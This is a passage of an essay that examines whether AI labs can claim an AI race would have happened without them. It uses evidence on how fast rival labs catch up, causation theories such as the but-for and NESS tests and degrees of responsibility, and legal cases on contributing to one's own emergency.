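The formula assumes that each company decides independently whether to pursue a given advance in AI. Since several rich companies are pursuing the same advances, the formula implies that each should be easy to replace. But if three of them started because they saw a fourth do so, they are not three independent chances that someone would have pursued those advances without the fourth.

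Real cases of a major participant being removed from a field are rare, but Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied some in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After an eminent life scientist died early, collaborators published less in that scientist's field, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The outsiders stepped in, as the "anyway" reply predicts, but they drew on different earlier work and took the fields in new directions. An AI race without a certain lab might also have taken a different course, which could have been safer or more dangerous.

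Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, has taken both sides on how much individuals matter. In February 2016 he wrote to Elon Musk that AI could not yet be built because key ideas were missing, and that powerful ideas come from top people. In July 2017 he wrote that the right algorithms would be found once there was enough hardware, just as physicists would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. The second email was a request for more hardware, which may have influenced his argument. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during its litigation with Musk. If Sutskever was right in 2016, losing a handful of researchers could have delayed the field by years, but if he was right in 2017, the date depended mostly on chips and money, and almost any well-funded lab would have sufficed.

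### How quickly rivals catch up

Researchers can measure how far the followers are behind for current AI models, and at the top the gap has almost closed. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on an index that combines many tests of AI capability into one score. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and Google's best model tied with another Anthropic model behind them. If any one of the three companies had vanished that day, the best available score would not have changed.

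Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In an earlier comparison, it found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen.

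*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with the date a public closed model first scored as high. Several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which compares the best open-weight model with the closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

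The measurements are too imprecise to support the conclusion a lab might draw from them, that without it AI would be between zero and seven months behind where it is now. They cover public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The measured gap also depends on the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models weeks or months apart and seldom with identical scores. An analyst can compare a follower's model with the leader's model that scored just above or just below it, or can fit smooth curves to both labs' scores, and each method gives a different gap. The gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because another 29 days had passed.

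Catch-up times measure how fast a follower moves after seeing the leader succeed, so even a perfect measurement would not tell the lab how soon others would have made the same advance without it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, matched it with its R1 model 4.3 months later. By then labs knew from o1-preview that the approach worked, whereas a lab that wanted to spend heavily on it before o1-preview would have been taking a risk.

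DeepSeek would probably have taken more than 4.3 months if no other lab had shown the way. How much longer depends on whether a third lab, such as Google, would soon have made the same demonstration. So catch-up times are better evidence that a top lab is easy to replace when other labs are level with it than when it is the first to try something.

### Labs that depend on each other

The leading labs are also connected by their origins. Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and in March 2023 Musk started xAI, which OpenAI describes as a competitor.

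Musk's emails show that OpenAI's leaders, too, privately gave each other fear of rivals as one of the reasons for moving faster. In February 2016 Musk warned his colleagues that Google's DeepMind was more likely to succeed with each year that passed, and he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, so they are not a neutral sample.

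An early lab is harder to replace than the number of its rivals suggests, because some of those rivals might not exist without it. Without OpenAI, for example, Anthropic and xAI might never have been founded. No other lab grew out of the most recent entrant, so the others would still have been founded without it.

Followers can also learn directly from a leader's products through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, November 2026). In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and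 had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They described the work in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is not illegal, and it can't reproduce everything a leading model does. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters did not name any of the three, and the official's government has to defend its policy of restricting China's access to chips.

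Even on the second view, distillation weakens the argument that American labs must hurry because China would get there anyway. If Chinese labs get some of their speed from American models, slower American progress would slow them too. The Shanghai researchers made a related point when they warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

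No single American lab could slow Chinese developers much on its own, though. If Anthropic had never released a model, they could still have used OpenAI's. They depend on the American labs as a group, and each lab can correctly say that its own absence would have made little difference.

Another sign of dependence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

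METR is quite uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other labs are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

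If the leader has doubled its speed, a four-month gap now represents as much progress as an eight-month gap did before. Yet the Chinese flagships in Raschka's comparison have not fallen further behind. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Perhaps AI is speeding up research at Moonshot too, or Moonshot is learning from what the leaders do. Either explanation would produce the same gap, but the first would support the "anyway" reply and the second would weaken it.

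Anthropic's redactions are more revealing. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Every company keeps trade secrets, and information that stays secret does not speed anyone up. But a lab that expects a description of its progress to accelerate its rivals can hardly also claim that they would have moved just as fast without that progress.

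Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model may be a better test. If its rivals keep to their plans, that will be some evidence that they are not following its lead, though a six-week delay is a much smaller change than the company's absence would be. If they also slow down, the claim that the race would have happened anyway will look weaker.

### When every lab enters because it expects the others to

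In a bank run, each depositor withdraws her money because she expects the others to withdraw theirs. When the bank fails, each can truthfully say that it would have failed anyway, even if she had left her money in. But the bank would have survived if all of them had left their money in.

An AI race can start in the same way. Imagine three labs, A, B and C. Each would prefer to stay out if the other two did, but will enter if it expects at least one of them to. Each of them expects the others to enter, so they all do, and their expectations turn out to be correct. If A had stayed out, B and C would still have expected each other to enter, and there would have been a race between them. The same is true of B and of C. But if all three had expected restraint, there would have been no race for any of them to point to. (Economists have built formal models of such races, with costs and probabilities,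 but this much needs none.)

The example depends on there being three labs. With only two, either could have prevented the race by staying out, because the other would have had nobody to race against. The example also depends on why B and C expected each other to enter. If they expected it only because they saw A enter, then A's absence would have prevented the race, and A can't claim that it would have happened anyway. Someone judging a real lab therefore needs to know when each rival decided to enter and what it believed at the time. Private emails are better evidence of this than speeches made years later.

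In other races, some labs might have entered regardless of what they expected the others to do, because they wanted profits or scientific glory, or believed that AI would cure diseases. If enough labs were like that, the race would have happened even if no lab had feared another, and the reply would hold for all of them together as well as for each alone.

The evidence on AI labs is mixed. Google was working on a chatbot before it had to worry about ChatGPT, so it probably would have built advanced AI without a race, though it was in no great hurry to release the chatbot. Amodei gives the benefits of AI as one reason not to stop, and that reason would remain if every rival disappeared. But Altman's email and Musk's were about who would get there first, and Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. I think the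 labs would have developed the technology even if they hadn't feared each other, but that fear accounts for much of their speed.

Predicting that an AI race is inevitable can also help cause it. When the head of a lab says publicly that others will build dangerous AI whatever anyone does, investors and rival labs who believe it have one more reason to join the race. The lab may later cite their entry as proof that its prediction was right.

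A lab that had no way to change what its rivals expected can reasonably argue that it controlled only its own decision, so the only fair comparison is with a world in which it alone stayed out. But some labs could have publicly offered to stay out or slow down if their rivals did the same. A lab whose rivals refused such an offer has good evidence that the race did not depend on it, while a lab that never made one doesn't know how its rivals would have answered.

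## Identifying causes when no single one was necessary

Suppose a lab shows that the race would have happened without it. Under the but-for test, that lab did not cause the race. But if five labs are racing and any two would have been enough for a race, the other four can make the same argument. The test then implies that no lab caused the race, even though the race consists entirely of what the labs did.

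The two campers' fire resembles a standard example in law and philosophy, in which two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, though either fire would have been enough. Under the but-for test, neither person burned it down. American courts dealt with merging fires in railway cases in 1920 and 1927, and H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made the example famous in *Causation in the Law*.

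Almost everyone treats this result as a defect of the test, because the house did burn and nothing else burned it. Under the test, people also don't count as causes of a harm when they had more help than they needed. If it takes 14 people to push a bus over a cliff and exactly 14 push, each of them is a but-for cause of the wreck, but if 20 push, none of them is. In the same way, each lab in a two-lab race is a but-for cause of the race, but if a third lab joins, none of them is.

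### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Hart and Honoré proposed a different test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed. It goes by the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The computer scientist Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it roughly as follows:

1. List some conditions that actually held, including the possible cause.
2. Check that together they were enough for the outcome.
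3. Remove the possible cause, and check that the rest were not enough.

Under the NESS test, a condition was a cause if it belongs to some list of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Unlike the but-for test, NESS allows the list to leave out other things that happened. For example, if two fires reach a house and either alone would have burned it down, we can test one fire by listing it and the house's dry timber, but not the other fire. These are enough to burn the house down, and the timber alone is not, so the fire was a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire.

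Suppose there are five labs, A to E. To test whether A was a cause of the race, we list A's entry, B's entry and background conditions such as the supply of chips and money. The list is sufficient for a race because two labs are enough. Without A's entry it is no longer sufficient, because B cannot race alone. A was therefore a cause, and so was B. Pairing C, D or E with any other lab shows that each of them was a cause too.

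The test excludes some companies. Suppose a sixth company announced an AI lab but never hired anyone, and nobody reacted. Two real labs are enough for a race without the announcement, and adding it to one real lab would not create a race. The sixth company is not needed on any list, so it was not a cause.

Under the NESS test, a lab can be right that the race would have happened anyway and still have helped cause it. The test does not settle the moral question of whether a lab can be at fault for a contribution that made no difference.

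### When one cause gets there first

The NESS test has trouble with pre-emption. In an example that Halpern takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David, not Claire, killed her. But the poison and Pamela's drinking the tea seem to form a set sufficient for her death, and the set is not sufficient without the poison, so the poisoning seems to pass the test as a cause.

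Wright answers that the poison caused the death only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the shorter list was already sufficient, because anyone who drinks the tea ends up dead, whether from the poison or from something faster. And if we must add that Pamela was alive, perhaps we must also add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. Halpern concludes that the test needs a proper definition of "sufficient", which probably requires a model of how each event leads to the next.

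In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use a causal model to analyze a case in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's equally accurate rock arrives. If the model includes only who threw, it can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. If it also includes whose rock hit, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Then the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because his rock did not hit the bottle.

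A lab that says someone else would have taken its place is comparing itself to Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle just before Billy's would have. The lab may be right about the substitute, but the comparison concedes that the lab was a cause and the substitute was not. ChatGPT's release alarmed Google's management in 2022, while Google's own unreleased chatbot put no pressure on anyone. If Google was a few months from launching it, that limits how much OpenAI's release changed the timing, but it doesn't transfer OpenAI's part in the race to Google.

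A lab that enters late is more like Billy, at least if the question is who started the race. If A and B had been racing for three years when C arrived, C did not cause the race to begin. But C may be one of the causes of the race in its fourth year, because A and C would have been enough for a race that year and A alone would not have been.

### How finely to describe the outcome

The but-for test might seem to work if the outcome is described more precisely. Without lab C, the race would not have had the same five labs and the same release dates. Likewise, every other lab is a but-for cause of the race exactly as it happened.

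Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explain the problem with this using a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. The post-mortem found wounds to his brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him. If one marksman had held his fire, the barrister would have died in a slightly different way. But anyone asking who killed him wants to know why he died, not why he had that exact pattern of wounds.

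Describing the race very precisely also makes too many things count as its causes. If a caterer's late lunch delayed a product launch by an hour, the caterer is a but-for cause of the race exactly as it happened, but nobody would blame the caterer for the race.

The lab's excuse is a better guide to how to describe the outcome. If the excuse is that the lab lost testing time, that loss is the relevant outcome, as it was for the fifth lab, whose entry cut testing from nine weeks to eight.

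We also have to decide how finely to describe the causes. Halpern discusses another of Wright's examples, in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause an injury. The larger discharge is a but-for cause, because 13 units alone would not have caused the injury. Whether the smaller discharge is also a cause depends on whether we can divide the larger one. If we have to treat the 15 units as a single event, they are sufficient alone, and no sufficient list needs the other 13. But if we can list just 4 of the 15 units, they are enough only when combined with the other 13, so the smaller discharge is a cause too.

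Halpern suggests that the answer should depend on whether the larger polluter could choose how much to release. If it could, we can divide its 15 units into smaller amounts, but if it could only release all of them or none, we should treat them as a single amount.

AI labs can choose how much they contribute to a race by deciding how many researchers to hire, how much computing power to buy and how often to release a model. A small lab therefore can't avoid counting as a cause under the NESS test by saying that two giant labs' efforts were enough for a race. Unfortunately, by the same reasoning, a student who published one useful trick or an investor who bought a few shares can also count as a cause.

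### The insurers who said it would have happened anyway

Insurers made a version of the "anyway" reply to the UK Supreme Court in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, a case about losses from the first Covid-19 lockdown. Hamblen and Leggatt (2021) gave the main judgment. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, had brought the test case against eight insurers. Some of their policies covered business losses that followed a case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have closed businesses across the country in March 2020 even if there had been no cases near any particular policyholder.

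The judges accepted that this was probably true. But the regulator showed on a map that about twenty circles with a 25-mile radius cover England. If we applied the insurers' argument to each circle in turn, we would have to conclude that none of the outbreaks in England caused the lockdown.

Hamblen and Leggatt held that each case of Covid-19 could be a cause of the restrictions, although no single case was necessary or sufficient for them. They agreed that the but-for test gives the right answer in the vast majority of cases, but denied that every cause must pass it. In one of their examples, adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The judges thought it absurd to conclude that no one's push was a cause of the bus's destruction. In another example, a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous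 product when a majority would have been enough. The judges thought it reasonable to count every vote as a cause.

They then asked whether this reasoning still works with about 200,000 causes. Wright had argued that a match thrown into a raging forest fire contributes to it, however slightly. If a million people each threw one match and none of the matches counted, the fire would have no cause. Wright thought a person who throws one match should escape liability because the contribution is trivial.

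Hamblen and Leggatt disagreed with Wright to the extent that he treated causation as purely a question of fact. They held that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. In an insurance claim, the answer depends on which risks the insurers agreed to cover, and fault is irrelevant.

The judgment can't be applied directly to a dispute about prior fault, because fault is what that dispute has to settle. But a critic can still use the judges' examples, which do not depend on insurance. The judges' view also makes the student with one useful trick less of a problem. On Wright's view, the student is a cause but too minor to blame, whereas on the judges' view, someone asking who lost an excuse by helping to create a race may have no reason to count the student at all. Rules that require a "substantial" contribution have much the same effect.

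One of the insurers, QBE, made a second argument that a small lab might also use. Its lawyer proposed comparing the total number of cases inside the circle with the total outside, which would make the local cases too few to matter. The judges replied that the policies gave no way to choose the required share, whether half, 40% or 30%. They also said that the policyholder's loss could not be divided, because no part of it came from one group of cases alone. They conceded that weighing causes might be appropriate where the loss can be divided between them.

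The harm from an AI race may be partly divisible in this way, as it was when the fifth lab's entry accounted for one of the four missing weeks of testing. In that case, a lab that asks to be held responsible only for its own part has a better argument than QBE did.

### The heroin dealer and the home run

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Burrage v. United States* (2014) is more helpful to the labs. Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge that also involved oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of a drug that the defendant distributed. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage was sentenced to 20 years.

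The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction that carried this penalty. Justice Scalia wrote that "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause, and gave an example from baseball. If the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, everyone would agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, people would be surprised to read in a newspaper that it did.

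The prosecution wanted the Court to count a drug as a cause if it contributed to a combination of drugs that was a but-for cause of death. The Court noted that a leading textbook had proposed a similar rule for several people acting together. Under that rule, each person is a cause if their combined conduct was a but-for cause and the ordinary test would absolve each of them. This rule would cover all five labs. But according to the textbook, no court was known to have approved the rule by 1984, and the Supreme Court declined to read it into the statute.

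The Court did not decide what should happen when each cause was sufficient alone, as with the merging fires. An exception for such cases would not help a critic of the five labs, because no lab can race alone. Each lab, like each person pushing the bus, was neither necessary nor sufficient. If *Burrage* applied, no lab would count as a cause of the race.

But the Court's reasons were mostly about criminal punishment. Courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The Court asked how a contribution test could work under that standard, and whether it would be enough that a drug made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%. Someone judging a lab's excuse can tolerate more uncertainty, because the judgment won't send anyone to prison for 20 years.

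The Court also pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead of "results from". So *Burrage* supports a lab's excuse under a creation rule like the Model Penal Code's, which denies an excuse to a person for "bringing about" the emergency, but not under a rule that expressly covers contributions. Some creation rules may also work differently. Maine, which bars people from pleading an emergency they recklessly brought about, is one of five states the Court named as having special causation rules for concurrent causes.

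### Measuring each party's responsibility

Scalia's example is persuasive partly because it offers only two choices. It sounds wrong to say that the 5–2 victory resulted from the first home run, but it would also be odd to say that the run had nothing to do with it. Chockler and Halpern offer a scale between these answers. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Something that was not a cause has degree 0, and a but-for cause has degree 1.

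In the paper's main example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and the degree is 1.

Suppose that 14 of the 20 people are needed to move the bus. One person's push is decisive when exactly 13 others are pushing. Since 19 others are pushing, six would have to stop, and the person's degree is 1/(6 + 1) = 1/7. Lab A's entry is decisive when exactly one other lab is racing. There are four other labs, so three would have to stay out, and A's degree is 1/(3 + 1) = 1/4. In general, if *n* equal parties take part and *m* are needed, each has degree 1/(*n* − *m* + 1).

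| | Taking part | Needed | But-for causes? | NESS causes? | Degree of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging fires | 2 | 1 | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| Runs in a 5–2 win | 5 | 3 | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| Labs in a race | 5 | 2 | No | Yes | 1/4 |
| Votes in an 11–0 win | 11 | 6 | No | Yes | 1/6 |
| People pushing a bus | 20 | 14 | No | Yes | 1/7 |
| Votes in a 6–5 win | 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

These degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. The five labs' degrees add up to 1.25, and the twenty pushers' to almost 3. This is appropriate, because courts do not halve a murderer's sentence when there were two murderers.

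The exact numbers don't deserve much trust. Halpern calls the definition "naive" and mentions 1/2^*k* as an alternative, which would give each lab 1/8 and each pusher 1/64. The formula can also ignore size. If a voter with 1,000 votes that can be split and a voter with one vote both back the winner, the voter with one vote still has degree 1/2. Likewise, a tiny lab could get the same 1/4 as the market leader.

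The formula also assigns more responsibility to anyone who is hard to replace, even if they are less to blame. If all five labs depend on one chipmaker, there would be no race without it, so the chipmaker has degree 1 and each lab only 1/4. Few people would call the chipmaker four times as blameworthy. Chockler and Halpern say their measure deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives a party had, both of which matter for moral judgment.

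A lab's degree falls as more rivals enter, from 1 in a race of two to 1/4 in a race of five, but only if those rivals entered independently of it. If C, D and E entered only because A did, then without A there would be only B and no race, so A's degree stays at 1 however many rivals it attracts.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as a party's expected degree of responsibility given its beliefs when it acted. Suppose A's founders thought it equally likely that one other lab would enter or that four would. Their degree of blame is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. If they had been certain that four others would enter, it would be 1/4. A founder's confidence that the race is inevitable therefore reduces blame on this measure, but counts against the founder under an exposure rule. Chockler and Halpern's definition also allows a judge to use what founders ought to have believed, so that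 they don't benefit from convenient beliefs.

### How people assign responsibility

Lagnado and colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow the formula. They asked 40 people recruited online to judge contestants in a game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams needed only one success to win, some needed everyone to succeed, and some had mixed rules. The participants rated how critical one player was before the game and how responsible that player was for the result afterwards.

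People rated a player as more responsible the closer the player came to being decisive. In one set of games, the average rating was 48 when two other players' results would have had to change to make the player decisive, 58 when one would have, and 82 or 90 when the player was already decisive. People gave players who made no difference, whom the but-for test would not hold responsible at all, more than half as much responsibility as decisive players.

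The predictions of Chockler and Halpern's formula had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with 0.74 for the but-for test. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the researchers also accounted for how critical the player had seemed beforehand. Two players who were equally close to being decisive could get average ratings of 25 and 66, because the first had teammates who could replace him and the second's success was essential.

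Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *Finding fault* that people blame a player more when there are more ways that player could have decided the outcome. If people judge AI labs similarly, five interchangeable labs would each get some responsibility for the race, and a lab that had seemed indispensable would get more. A founder who told investors that nobody else could do the work would have trouble arguing later that other labs could have done it.

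However, missing a dot isn't wrongdoing, and the players on a team all wanted the same result. So the experiments are better evidence that people reject the but-for test than of how much they would blame a company.

There is also evidence that people accept the "anyway" reply to some extent. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged two people whose successive actions led to a death. The more likely they thought the death would have been without the first person, the less they blamed him. The researchers found no such relation for the second person. Participants also tended to blame the second person more, even though they thought the death slightly more likely to have happened without him (23%) than without the first (15%). So people seem to consider more than who was necessary when they assign blame.

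### When nobody could have prevented the race

Some computer scientists use a stricter test, under which a party is responsible for an outcome only if it had a strategy that would have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, require the strategy to work whatever the others do. If two factories pollute a river and it takes the pollution from both to kill the fish, each is responsible, because either could have saved the fish by stopping. But some bad outcomes leave a responsibility gap, meaning that no single party is responsible.

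Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, give the example of a dean who hands a decision to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote on paper ballots. No member can guarantee either result, so none is ever responsible for the outcome. The dean is responsible because he could have made the decision himself.

The five labs are like the committee without the dean. If any one lab stays out, the other four can still race. No lab had a strategy that was sure to prevent the race, so no lab is responsible for it.

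Jiang and Naumov show that a responsibility gap can sometimes be closed if the parties act in turn and see what those before them chose. In their example, a dance team needs a man and a woman in matching costumes, and three members who choose separately turn up in red, white and blue. If Ann chooses first, Bob can match her, so he is responsible if the team is disqualified.

Assuming that the labs decide in turn helps much less in identifying who is responsible. Suppose they decide in the order A to E, and A and B enter. B's entry turned A's solitary work into a race, but on this view B is not responsible, because C, D or E could have entered in its place. A lab is responsible only if, when its turn comes, too few others are left to make a race without it. E would be responsible, for example, if only one of the first four had entered and E then joined it.

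This test excuses even more than the but-for test. Suppose again that C, D and E entered only because A did. A is then a but-for cause of the race, but A still had no sure way to prevent the race, because the others were free to race without it. The test also excuses the twenty people who pushed the bus and the two people who set fire to the house. Anyone who rejects the but-for test because of these cases has at least as much reason to reject this test as an account of causation.

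Naumov and Tao regard a responsibility gap as a flaw in how a group makes decisions, which designers should try to minimise, rather than as a reason to clear its members of blame. They prove that when everyone can see all earlier moves, a group avoids such gaps only if, however events unfold, someone at some point can secure either outcome alone. No lab has that power over the race, but a government that could license or stop all of them might.

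The labs also had more power to prevent the race together than separately. Any four of the five could have done this by staying out, because the fifth would have had nobody to race. The gap in responsibility covers only the race. Each lab had a sure way to prevent the release of its own dangerous model, so under this test it is responsible for that release and still needs an excuse.

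## How tribunals judged a state's contribution to its own crisis

Under the NESS test, all five labs are causes of their race, but the test doesn't specify how large a lab's part must be before the lab loses its excuse. International courts and tribunals have faced the same problem in applying Article 25, the International Law Commission's contribution rule for states that plead necessity. Judges have rarely had to apply this rule to an emergency that the state caused only in part. Most of the decisions concern the collapse of Argentina's economy in 2001 and 2002, and they contradict each other.

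### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it. Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", arguing that the project endangered Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the flood plain.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, rejected Hungary's plea in 1997 in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. It found that the dangers were too uncertain in 1989 to be imminent, and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the river water. It added that even a proven emergency would not have excused Hungary, because Hungary "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about".

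The Court inferred this from Hungary's conduct since 1977. Hungary signed the treaty after many technical studies, so it presumably knew the situation as scientists then understood it. In 1983 it asked to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons. In 1989 it asked to speed the work up, and three months later it stopped work.

The judges did not ask whether the danger would have existed without Hungary's help, though they had some reason to. People extracting building materials had deepened the riverbed downstream of Nagymaros before 1980, so part of the threat to Budapest's water did not come from the dams. The Court mentioned this only as a reason to doubt Hungary's account of the danger. It also saw no need to examine Hungary's claim that Czechoslovakia had contributed by breaking the treaty, because Hungary's own part was enough to settle the question.

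Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, finds the connection between these facts and the Court's conclusion unclear. He has a point, because signing a treaty does not make a river more dangerous, though a state that knew the risks when it signed has good reason to be held to its promise, as it would be under an exposure rule. Asking the builders to hurry is closer to a contribution. A lab that urged its industry to move faster and pleaded three months later that everyone was moving too fast would be in much the same position.

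### Argentina's collapse and the gas investors

In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas industry and fixed the peso's value at one US dollar. To attract foreign investors, it promised that gas companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them in line with American producer prices. Then the economy failed. In the *LG&E* case, a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, later found that by December 2001 unemployment had reached almost 25% and nearly half the population was living in poverty. The government limited cash withdrawals, tens of people died in riots and looting, and the president resigned. In January 2002 an Emergency Law abolished the dollar tariffs, and the peso lost much of its value. American companies with stakes in the gas industry sued under a 1991 investment treaty, saying that Argentina had broken its promises.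 Argentina pleaded necessity, arguing that it could not let gas prices follow the dollar while a quarter of its people could not afford enough food.

Separate tribunals of three arbitrators heard four of these cases. Argentina's plea failed in *CMS* in 2005, succeeded in *LG&E* in 2006, and failed in *Enron* and *Sempra* in 2007.

### One crisis, opposite findings

The *Sempra* tribunal at ICSID recorded two accounts of what caused the crisis. The investors and their economist, Sebastián Edwards, blamed Argentina's government for failing to use the 1990s to control its budget, make the labour market more flexible, open foreign trade and keep the fixed exchange rate credible. Argentina and its economist, Nouriel Roubini, blamed shocks from abroad, including the Asian and Russian financial crises, Brazil's devaluation and the rising dollar. But Roubini conceded that budget deficits, debt and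 a rigid economy had also contributed, and Edwards gave the outside shocks a limited role. Both economists therefore accepted that the crisis had domestic and foreign causes, but they disagreed about how much each contributed.

The *CMS* tribunal had already accepted that the crisis had both domestic and outside causes, as "in most crises of this kind". It traced Argentina's part to a crisis in the 1980s and to government policies in the 1990s. It held that these policies and their shortcomings had contributed significantly, and that the outside causes had added to the difficulties but did not release Argentina from responsibility. It quoted the Commission's requirement that a contribution be substantial, but did not explain how it had measured Argentina's contribution.

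The *Enron* tribunal wrote, in a passage quoted in ICSID's *Decision on the Application for Annulment of the Argentine Republic* (2010), that the truth lay "somewhere in between" the two sides' accounts. It concluded that "to an extent there has been a substantial contribution", because the burden did not fall entirely on outside causes. This does not follow, since the same would be true if Argentina had contributed only 5%, which few people would call substantial. The tribunal could have relied on Edwards, who had written that outside causes played a minor role compared with Argentina's policies, but it did not explicitly adopt his estimate.

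*Sempra* adds little to this. Mondaq, a legal commentary publisher, noted that the two tribunals rejected the necessity plea in several pages of almost identical discussion, including the finding that Argentina had contributed substantially to its own crisis.

The *LG&E* tribunal found the opposite, writing in its ICSID decision that there was "no serious evidence in the record that Argentina contributed to the crisis". It reasoned that the investors had not proved a contribution and that the Argentine government had tried by all available means to make the crisis less severe. Unlike the other tribunals, it did not sort the causes into domestic and foreign ones.

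The government's efforts to contain the crisis are weak evidence that it did not help cause it, since a government can do both. They would matter more if the accusation were that Argentina had made the crisis worse once it was under way. The tribunal may also have had less reason to go into detail, because it rested its decision mainly on a clause in the investment treaty that allowed measures necessary for public order and essential security, and discussed Article 25 only as further support.

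The *LG&E* tribunal found that Argentina's emergency lasted from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 and excused the state for that period. The investors had to bear the losses they suffered during it.

The *Sempra* tribunal at ICSID studied the *LG&E* decision before departing from it, and attributed the disagreement among earlier tribunals mainly to how each had assessed the facts. The *LG&E* tribunal had found the crisis severe enough to justify a plea of necessity, while the *CMS* and *Enron* tribunals had not. That explains the disagreement about severity but doesn't settle how far the government was at fault, because even a very severe crisis can be largely the government's doing.

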